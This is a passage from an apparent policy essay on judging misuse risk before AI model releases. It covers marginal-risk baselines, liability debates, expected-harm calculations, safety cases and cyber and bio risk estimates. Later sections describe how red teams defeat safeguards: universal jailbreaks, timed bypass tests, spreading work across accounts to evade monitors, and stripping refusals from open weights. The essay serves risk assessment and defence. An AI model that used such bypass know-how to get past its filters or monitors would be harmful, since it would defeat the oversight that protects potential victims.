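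These replies address the accumulation problem, but they lose much of what made marginal risk attractive. If the baseline is a world without AI, the estimate includes nearly all the harm that AI makes possible, which is close to a full count. A limit on total risk could also force a developer to withhold a model that added no risk, because careless rivals had already reached the limit. Someone would need the authority to set that limit and divide it among competing companies.

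A developer can avoid some of this by reporting both comparisons. The developer of the fifteenth model in the example would report increases of 5 per cent over the previous release and 108 per cent over the level without AI. The first figure measures the effect of its own decision, and the second measures how much risk has grown overall. Neither is enough to decide whether to release the model, but a regulator who saw only the 5 per cent would have little reason to intervene.

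### How far open models trail closed ones

The claim that criminals could use another model is easiest to defend when that model has open weights, because nobody can monitor its users or block them. But the best models are closed, so the argument depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines results from many tests, the gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

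AISI's estimate covers only hacking. It puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The leading open model in its tests, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 and matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. The network had no active defenders, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations.

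In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

The real gap could be larger than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, though it described its data as imperfect. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, cautions that standard tests run models without the coding tools that developers train them to use. AISI, however, thinks its method probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

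These estimates all imply that when a closed model advances the frontier, no open model matches it on the day of its release. Withholding the model, or restricting it to vetted customers, could delay wider access to its abilities by several months. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. Whether the benefits of the delay outweigh its drawbacks depends on how much they repair.

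The argument from marginal risk is much stronger when a new open model only matches an open model released last year than when it matches a closed one, even if the closed one has been available for months. A gang that keeps losing its accounts on a hosted service would gain from having a copy that nobody can take away.

The gap also depends on what developers decide to release. GLM-5.2 could narrow it only because Z.AI published the weights. If every open-weight developer assumes a rival will soon publish an equally capable model, each can conclude that its own release adds little risk, even though together the releases would give defenders less time to prepare.

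## The case for holding users and deployers responsible instead

A full count and a count of added risk both require the developer to estimate what criminals will do with its model. Other writers think the law should deal with the criminals instead. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI with a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write special rules for making hammers. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has money at stake.

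On this view, the person who misuses a model is responsible for that misuse, and the developer should not have to answer before release for what strangers might do. Legislators should instead prohibit harmful uses, whatever tool is involved, and set extra rules for deployers in risky settings such as hospitals.

Most people who make this argument are writing about regulation and lawsuits, not about how to calculate residual risk. But developers have less reason to estimate the risk of their customers' crimes if no court or regulator will hold them responsible for those crimes. Supporters don't object to developers estimating this risk voluntarily. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from a16z, recommends that developers not face extra liability for trying to anticipate harmful uses.

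### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have written part of the full count into law. The amended text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

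The developer also had to test what other people could do with the model after changing it, including by removing its safeguards. But like the marginal-risk approach, the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they predicted that it would hamper innovation because it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected to "applying liability to downstream use" in a statement quoted in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*.

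Open-source advocates made the same case with other comparisons. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, wrote that a model's creator, like the developer of a web browser or word processor, cannot prevent every harmful use. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that if makers of electric motors were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. That might mean fewer guided bombs, but it would also mean no blenders or dialysis machines.

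Howard and Ng, criticising earlier drafts of the bill, objected that no developer can guarantee its model will never cause harm. The amended bill required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in accident law, rather than a guarantee, and it allowed a release if the remaining risk was reasonable. Also, unlike a developer that runs its own hosted service, a motor maker cannot refuse a particular job after the sale.

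Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, who ran an AI start-up and had opposed the bill, to propose new guardrails.

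However, Newsom also wrote that safety protocols were necessary and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His veto therefore supports rules that depend on how people use a model, but not leaving everything to the courts or exempting developers from all duties before release. The following year, he signed a narrower law on frontier developers.

### What deployers know

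A developer cannot test its model in every setting where someone will use it. An answer about drug doses may be useful to a pharmacist but dangerous in an app for teenagers, and the company that built the app may be the only one that knows who is asking. Ng concludes that safety is a property of applications, not models.

An article in Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software. Before release, a tester would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. The article calls this "practically impossible" and proposes checking systems continuously while they are in use, much as governments oversee drivers and doctors. Howard would concentrate regulation on uses in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

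The case for holding deployers responsible is a good argument for giving them duties of their own, but it does less to excuse the developer, partly because the two roles often overlap. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, so a rule for deployers would apply to it anyway. In other cases there is no deployer to supervise the user, as when a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

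Deployers also have to rely on what developers tell them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' safety practices and testing as often highly opaque. For example, a clinic can't tell whether the developer tested how easily someone could trick the model into revealing patients' records.

No one can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating such a model one use at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole". The witness accepted rules for particular uses but argued that some of the most extreme risks come from the model itself.

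### Small firms, open research and privacy

Duties on developers cost money, which large companies can afford more easily. a16z warns of a "liability cartel", in which only a few rich companies can survive the lawsuits. SB 1047's $100 million threshold was meant to spare small firms, but a16z (2024) replied in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that even young AI companies routinely spent more than that on training. Several companies it had funded had raised well over $100 million.

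Making developers liable for what people do with their published weights could hurt open research most, because a developer's safest choice would be not to publish. Howard points out that nearly all academic AI research, including research on safety, depends on open-source software.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue that rules on use can burden the industry as much as rules on models, and "often much more so", citing the EU AI Act and similar bills in US states. A rule about medical AI applies to every clinic that uses the technology, and clinics that can't afford to comply may not buy the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large developers as companies, rather than regulating individual models or uses.

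Supporters of user responsibility also worry about privacy. A developer that is held responsible for what its users do has a reason to read and store their conversations and ask for identity documents. Many people talk to chatbots about illness, debt or trouble at work, and very few of them are planning a crime. a16z argues that liability rules should not give companies strong incentives to limit privacy or censor speech.

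Punishing users also requires evidence, and the police may need a developer's records to find out who wrote a fraudulent message. But a court order for one suspect's account exposes far fewer people than a system that scans everyone's messages. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against constant monitoring than against keeping some records.

Supporters of a full count reply that the developer is often best placed to prevent harm, which is also a common reason in law for making someone liable. a16z concedes that this argument has "intuitive appeal", but responds with the example of an app that refuses illegal requests at first and gives in after repeated manipulation. To bring that risk close to zero, the company might have to refuse whole subjects or give vaguer answers, which would make the app worse for everyone. That is a real drawback, but a full count does not require zero risk.

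### When another person's act breaks the chain

This view is based on the legal idea that one person's deliberate act can end another person's responsibility. Under US tort law, people generally have to pay for harm their carelessness causes. If someone else then does something the careless person had no reason to expect, a court may treat that act as a superseding cause and excuse the careless person.

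In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked from a derailed railway car and a man struck a match near it. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no duty to expect such a crime.

A deliberate crime does not always free others from liability for the harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of a Washington apartment building. The landlord knew of earlier crimes there but had let security decline. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable because proper security should have guarded against this kind of attack. Many states also allow victims to sue a bar that served an obviously drunk customer who later hurt them.

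A frontier developer would struggle to compare itself to the railway. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that severe misuse is among the main risks developers have publicly promised to reduce. A company that has tested whether its model helps people write ransomware can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen that use.

Foreseeing a crime is not enough to make a developer liable. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present, and it requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts also sometimes decline to hold a company responsible for misuse it could foresee. States have disagreed about this in gun cases and may disagree about AI.

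a16z wants courts to begin by presuming that the user is liable for what a model produces at the user's request. A victim could overcome the presumption if the fault clearly lay with the developer, for example because it had designed the product to break the law. Even a16z would allow some duties of care, provided they covered only harm that a developer could reasonably have anticipated and had meaningfully contributed to. Much of the misuse in developers' own threat models could meet the first condition, so the harder disagreement is over what counts as a meaningful contribution.

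A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defines a "substantial alteration" as a change that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that was the legal cause of the harm. This definition would make it hard for the developer of an open-weight model to blame someone who removed its safeguards, because developers know that people do this.

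### Fraud and mass-casualty attacks

Suppose a gang uses a model to write messages that appear to come from a bank, and takes $50,000 from a retired couple. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves AI. If the police catch the gang and some of the money is left, a court can punish the criminals and order them to repay the couple.

If the gang is abroad or has spent the money, the couple may get nothing from it, and probably nothing from the developer either. Noema considers a case in which a developer does all the standard testing, but someone still bypasses its safeguards and runs a huge internet scam. Under current law, the developer is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need more capacity to enforce existing law.

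The approach works better against an identifiable deployer. If a bank's AI system rejects loan applicants because of their race, the victims know whom to sue. The bank has money to pay them and a licence to lose, so it has a reason to check the system before using it.

Suppose someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, kills 10,000 people and dies in the attack. In its letter to Wiener, a16z pointed out that federal law already prohibits weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The law on biological weapons also covers attempts, so the police don't have to wait for an attack. But prison does not deter someone who expects to die. At $10 million for each death, the claims would come to $100 billion, and a court cannot collect damages from an attacker with no money.

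The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) cites the possibility of such an attack to argue that developers should be strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness. It warns of harm that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A large developer could pay more than a dead terrorist could, but paying $100 billion would still bankrupt many companies, and no payment would undo the deaths.

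Ramakrishnan doubts that lawsuits alone can control risks of this size, whoever the defendant is. Developers have a reason not to investigate dangers, because doing so creates evidence that victims could later use against them. He also fears that strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful abilities, because they would pay for the harm without receiving most of the benefit to society. He concludes that the government or neutral experts need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs.

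### Replies and a middle view

Supporters of user responsibility can make an exception for the worst cases. a16z accepts that liability may need to be different where lives are at stake or harm could spread through society, though the areas it names are medicine, mental health and products for children. The essay *Responsibility follows control* favours separate rules for each party, based on what that party controls. It would still allow the government to block a release in rare cases, but only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

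A biological attack might well meet that test. But applying the test before release would mean estimating the misuse, so for the most severe harms the exception requires the same estimate that this view was meant to spare developers.

Other opponents of government approval worry more about who would hold the power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in 2026 that the US executive could already keep a model off the market without publishing its reasons, meeting a set threshold or offering an appeal. A president could use that power against a company whose chatbot seemed too "woke". This is a good reason to limit the government's discretion, but a developer could still count misuse in its own assessment.

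Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026) in response to Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. He opposes licensing, arguing that no single licensing body could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology, and that it would hold too much power and attract political pressure. But he also thinks the hands-off approach that worked for computers and the internet is unlikely to work for AI.

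Ball would require developers to be open about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would fund government tests for threats to national security. Private organisations such as METR would inspect the largest developers to check whether their safeguards work as claimed. Developers would not need a licence to release a model, but outsiders could find out if a developer had underestimated the danger.

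## A worked calculation that shows where the views part

A short calculation can estimate the harm that a release adds in an average year through one kind of misuse:

expected added harm = serious attempts a year × share that safeguards fail to stop × share that monitoring fails to stop in time × uplift × harm per success

- *Serious attempts* are made by people or groups who set out to cause the harm with the model's help and put real effort into it. Someone who types one alarming question out of curiosity doesn't count.
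- *The share that safeguards fail to stop* is the fraction of attempts that still get useful help despite refusals, filters and access limits.
- *The share that monitoring fails to stop in time* is the fraction of the remaining attempts that the developer doesn't detect and cut off before the attackers have what they need. Account bans belong here, because a developer has to notice misuse before it can ban anyone.
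- *Uplift* is the number of percentage points the model adds to an attempt's chance of success.
- *Harm per success* is the average damage from one successful attack, in money or lives.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model as a public hosted service and is worried about cyberattacks on power and water companies. The figures here are illustrative. The developer expects 1,000 serious attempts a year, each by a different person. Its safeguards stop 95 per cent of them, which leaves 50. Monitoring stops 60 per cent of those, which leaves 20. Each of these 20 people would have had a 3 per cent chance of success with older tools, and the model raises it to 5 per cent, an uplift of two percentage points. The release therefore adds 0.4 successful attacks a year (20 × 0.02), or two every five years. If each causes $1 billion of damage, the expected added harm is $400 million a year.

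### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption changed | People who get past both barriers | Uplift (percentage points) | Extra attacks a year | Expected added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | $400 million |
| Everyone obeys the conditions of use | 0 | 2 | 0 | $0 |
| Monitoring catches only 20% of those who pass the safeguards | 40 | 2 | 0.8 | $800 million |
| There are no safeguards or monitoring | 1,000 | 2 | 20 | $20 billion |
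| A rival model already gives 1.5 of the 2 points | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $100 million |

The conditions of use forbid these attacks, so there would be no attempts if everyone obeyed the conditions. A developer that relies on contracts with vetted customers makes the same assumption about a smaller group. If shared logins let ten more attackers past the access checks, monitoring would have to deal with 60 attackers instead of 50, and the estimate would rise to 0.48 attacks a year.

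The case with no safeguards or monitoring is close to an open-weight release after someone has stripped out the model's refusals. The two barriers together cut extra attacks from 20 to 0.4, so a small change in either one matters. If the safeguards stopped 90 per cent of attempts instead of 95, twice as many people would get through and the expected harm would double.

### When both barriers fail together

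A monitor may catch 60 per cent of all attackers but only 20 per cent of those who have already beaten the filters. Someone who can word a request to get past a filter may also know how to spread the work over several accounts or make it look like ordinary security research. This is correlated failure, in which the same people, or the same kinds of request, defeat both barriers.

An ordinary test could easily miss the monitor's weakness against skilled attackers. Suppose the monitor would catch 590 of the 950 less skilled attackers and 10 of the 50 skilled ones. A developer that tested it on all 1,000 would correctly report that it catches 60 per cent. But if the developer applied that figure to the 50 skilled attackers who pass the safeguards, it would expect 20 to evade the monitor, when 40 would.

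Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two barriers that face the same inputs. If the first misses a share p₁ and the second a share p₂, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. When ρ is zero, only the simple product remains. In the example, p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.4, so the product is 0.02, or 20 people in 1,000. A correlation of only about 0.19 is enough to double that to 40. In tests on small, older models, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that multiplying separately measured failure rates understated how many attacks got through the whole set of safeguards. A second barrier is still worth having as long as it stops some of what the first lets through.

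Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. AI developers also commonly rely on several layers of protection, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "nobody says what a layer is worth". To find out, a developer can test its monitoring on people who have already got past the filters, or let a red team attack the complete system.

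### What a rival model changes

The last row of the table applies the marginal-risk argument. If a rival's model already raises an attacker's chance of success from 3 to 4.5 per cent, the new model adds only another half point. The same 20 people get through, but the release adds 0.1 attacks a year instead of 0.4.

That figure assumes that all 20 would otherwise have used the rival model. If only ten would have, the release adds the full two points for the other ten, and the total is 0.25 attacks a year. The figure also leaves out the harm that the rival is already causing. If the rival model had no safeguards and all 1,000 attackers used it, they would carry out 15 more attacks a year than without AI. The new developer could truthfully report adding 0.1 attacks a year, but many releases with similarly small effects can together cause a large increase.

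### Where the views part

People who disagree about release assessments could all accept the multiplication. They disagree about five things:

- **How well safeguards hold.** A developer might rely on a test in which its filters stopped 95 per cent of attempts, while a critic expects skilled attackers to do better than the testers did.
- **What monitoring catches.** The disagreement is partly about how skilled the attackers are and partly about how quickly the developer reacts.
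- **Whether people keep to the conditions of use.** An assessor who trusts contracts will expect fewer attempts, and fewer outsiders using a customer's account.
- **Which baseline is right.** The same release adds 0.4 attacks compared with older tools and 0.1 compared with a rival's model.
- **Who should answer for the rest.** Someone who wants users held responsible can accept the estimate of $400 million and still say that the attackers should answer for it, and that it shouldn't decide the release.

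Better evidence could narrow the disagreements about safeguards, monitoring and compliance, and could show what attackers would use if the developer withheld the model. But it can't settle whether an assessor should treat a dangerous rival model as an acceptable starting point, or who should be held responsible for the remaining harm.

### A safety case for misuse

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it can't help with a serious attack. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Once a model can help with one, the developer has to argue instead that the model's safeguards keep the risk low.

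*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer with a hosted AI assistant. The developer must show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The method covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts only attempts that a novice works on for more than two weeks.

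Clymer and colleagues differ from the five-term formula mainly in measuring safeguards by how long they delay an attacker, rather than by the share of attempts they stop. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to the harm. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how long this takes. The testers earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and should hold no shares in the company. When the developer catches testers, it adds the time they would have lost to a ban instead of banning them. A separate team measures that time by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

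The developer puts these results into an uplift model, along with several estimates from experts: the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long novices are willing to keep trying, and their chance of success after a given amount of work. The risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time people invest. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt. The developer calculates R once without the assistant and once with the assistant and its safeguards, and the difference is the uplift in risk.

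Suppose a novice using an assistant without safeguards would reach a 10 per cent chance of success after 10 weeks, and getting past safeguards takes another 15 weeks. With safeguards, the novice needs 25 weeks to reach the same chance, so one who gives up after 12 weeks would never reach it. In this model, safeguards reduce risk by delaying novices until they give up.

The model rests on six assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues say that some are false. One is that attempts are independent. That fails when someone finds a universal bypass, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and posts it online. Every attacker who sees it avoids the delay that the safeguards were supposed to cause.

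For this reason the red team keeps looking for bypasses after release, including on social media and black markets, and the developer updates its risk estimate. If the risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal bypass. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts.

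A month would be too long for an attack that someone could complete in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They call their uplift calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally better than no model. The safety case also relies on repairs after release, so it doesn't apply to open weights.

### Estimating cyber and biological risk

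A safety case argues for one conclusion about one model. Quantitative risk modelling starts by listing the ways a harm could happen and estimating each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Murray and colleagues also experimented with language models that simulated experts, which let them cover the other kinds.

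The results suggested that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. No single factor explained the increase, because AI helped attackers to try more often as well as to succeed more often. The five-term formula leaves out the extra attempts because it takes the number of attempts as given. If ten of the 20 people in the example would not have tried without the model, their whole 5 per cent chance of success is due to the release, not just two percentage points of it. The total then rises from 0.4 to 0.7 attacks a year.

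Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add a number for the form of release, which is 1 for a public hosted service, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for open weights. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Vetted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its public level to bring that below $1 billion.

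Anterola and colleagues chose the values for the forms of release themselves rather than measuring them, and say that a proper audit would need to know how often people get past identity checks and monitoring. They also left out the help that AI gives to defenders. They are confident only that the figure for public access would exceed $1 billion, which held for every estimate they considered of the existing cost of cybercrime, from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

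For biological attacks, they judged the evidence too thin to support a figure, but GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts one. It considers an AI system that enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The report estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding an average of 12,000 deaths a year. Most years would have no epidemic, and the figures imply about 1.4 million deaths in each one that occurred.

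*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. The two studies define the event differently, but both suggest that the risk could rise several-fold from a very low level.

Uplift measured in a laboratory can't go directly into the formula either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which a language model made people five times as successful at laboratory work. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. An attacker also has to obtain materials and spread the pathogen, and Anterola and colleagues point out that better information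 may help little if those physical steps remain very difficult.

### How far to trust the result

When attacks are rare, a developer can't easily check its estimate of how often they happen. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of 0.4 a year, there is a 67 per cent chance that none will happen in a given year. At 0.8 a year the chance is still 45 per cent, so a first year without attacks does little to show which rate is right. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, contrast this with floods, where analysts can compare their models with past records. Developers can't wait for similar records of AI catastrophes, because risk models are meant to help prevent them.

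Estimates of the number of attempts are often little better than guesses. The experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. If the number of attempts in the example were between 100 and 10,000, the expected harm would be between $40 million and $4 billion.

Errors in the five terms also multiply. Suppose the true value of each term could be anywhere from half to twice the developer's estimate. If all five estimates were wrong in the same direction, the result could be as low as $12.5 million or as high as $12.8 billion. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out. If each range also had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the errors followed a lognormal distribution, the combined 90 per cent range would be about $85 million to $1.9 billion. Murray and colleagues calculate such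 ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each term and records the result. They still advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

The errors in the five terms may well be related, and any of the ten pairs could be correlated. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume independence, although this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is better at writing malicious software is probably also better at helping an attacker avoid detection.

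Many of these risk models also cover only some of the ways a harm could happen, so Jackson and colleagues warn that their totals may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. A developer deciding whether a risk is below its limit needs a cautious or upper estimate. In the example, it could assume that monitoring catches none of the 50 people who pass the safeguards, which gives one extra attack a year, or $1 billion. If that is acceptable, the developer doesn't have to settle the argument about monitoring. If it also assumes that the safeguards stop nobody, the figure rises to $20 billion, and few AI models with this ability could pass. Clymer and colleagues worry that estimates this cautious would amount to "crying wolf".

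A rough model can still help a developer choose between improving safeguards and improving monitoring. If the two fail independently, raising the share of misuse attempts that safeguards stop from 95 to 97.5 per cent halves the expected harm, and so does raising the share that monitoring stops from 60 to 80 per cent. This holds whether there are 100 attempts a year or 10,000, so the developer can choose whichever improvement is cheaper.

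## How well safeguards withstand people trying to defeat them

The worked example assumed that safeguards stop 95 per cent of serious attempts at misuse. A developer needs good evidence for a figure like that, and most of the evidence comes from measuring how long red teams take to defeat the safeguards. Since 2024 the safeguards on the best-defended hosted models have become much harder to bypass, but skilled testers still get past them. Most of the protection on open-weight models remains easy to remove.

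### What each layer is meant to stop

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice from August 2026, separates measures that change the model from measures that control how people use it. Developers change the model by filtering its training data and training it to refuse, and they control its use through monitoring and access limits. Filters that check requests and answers in real time are a form of monitoring, but unlike account bans, they can act before the user gets any help.

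| Layer | What the developer does | Whom it should stop | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Removes text on a dangerous subject before training | People who rely on the model's own knowledge, including those who alter it | Remains, though further training may restore the knowledge |
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | People who ask plainly or use well-known tricks | Cheap to remove |
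| Input filter | Runs a separate AI system that checks each request | People whose wording gets past the refusals | Users can leave it out |
| Output filter | Runs a separate AI system that checks the answer as it appears | People whose requests looked harmless | Users can leave it out |

The filters are usually small AI systems called classifiers, which sort text into allowed and forbidden. Someone who finds wording that the model doesn't refuse still has to get past them. Anthropic made this point when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. It also said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but an outsider would also have to check whether the examples came from the model and whether they went beyond general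 public information before counting a claimed bypass.

Many published refusal rates measure only one layer of safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model avoided forbidden content in 97.9 per cent of difficult test conversations about violent crime and 82.2 per cent of those about harassment. OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. It separately estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in typical conversations, but the estimate left out its other safeguards, so it expected the real rates to be lower. Scoring errors can also distort the results. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score on hate speech, 86.8 per cent, to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

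### What counts as a bypass

Testing a model on a fixed set of harmful requests shows how it responds to those requests. A bypass test is harder for a model to pass because the testers can change their approach after each failure. They usually look for a universal bypass, which works across many questions, because someone planning a serious attack needs many answers and a trick that works for only one question may not help much.

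AISI counts a universal bypass as successful when it reliably extracts forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. Anthropic gives its testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model then uses a checklist to compare each answer with one from an unprotected model. A bypass counts as high-risk if it gets at least half as much detail as the unprotected model gives on more than five of the eight questions, and as universal if it does so on all eight.

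These thresholds matter because a bypass can make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 per cent of a set of very difficult science questions in normal use, but only 49 per cent and 32.3 per cent under two kinds of bypass. An attacker may therefore get a useless answer, though the difference between the two bypasses suggests that a better one would reduce accuracy less.

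### Government tests of hosted models

Basic techniques were enough to defeat safeguards in AISI's early tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the institute attacked four language models and got harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when it repeated the same attack five times.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that it had still found a universal bypass for every system it had tested, though the effort required had changed. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. Once the testers had a bypass for each system,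 however, the two bypasses worked about equally well.

Later results from AISI support this. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. If attackers build similar tools, the hours an expert needs to break safeguards by hand will become a less reliable guide to their strength. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This test concerned hacking and the earlier seven-hour one concerned biology, so the shorter time doesn't show that protection had weakened.

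Even within one model, some subjects are much better protected than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to bypass on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. AISI suggests two reasons: developers have built some filters only for biology, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Hacking is harder to block because defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions.

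Safeguards also vary between companies. Some recent systems could be bypassed with simple methods that anyone can find, and some gave harmful answers without any bypass. More capable models were not reliably safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is well protected because it is more capable than the last one, or because a rival's model did well.

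### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how filters perform under attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which used one filter for requests and another for answers. The developers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules on what to allow and block, and used it to generate examples for training both filters. Red teams attacked the system for thousands of hours. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real requests.

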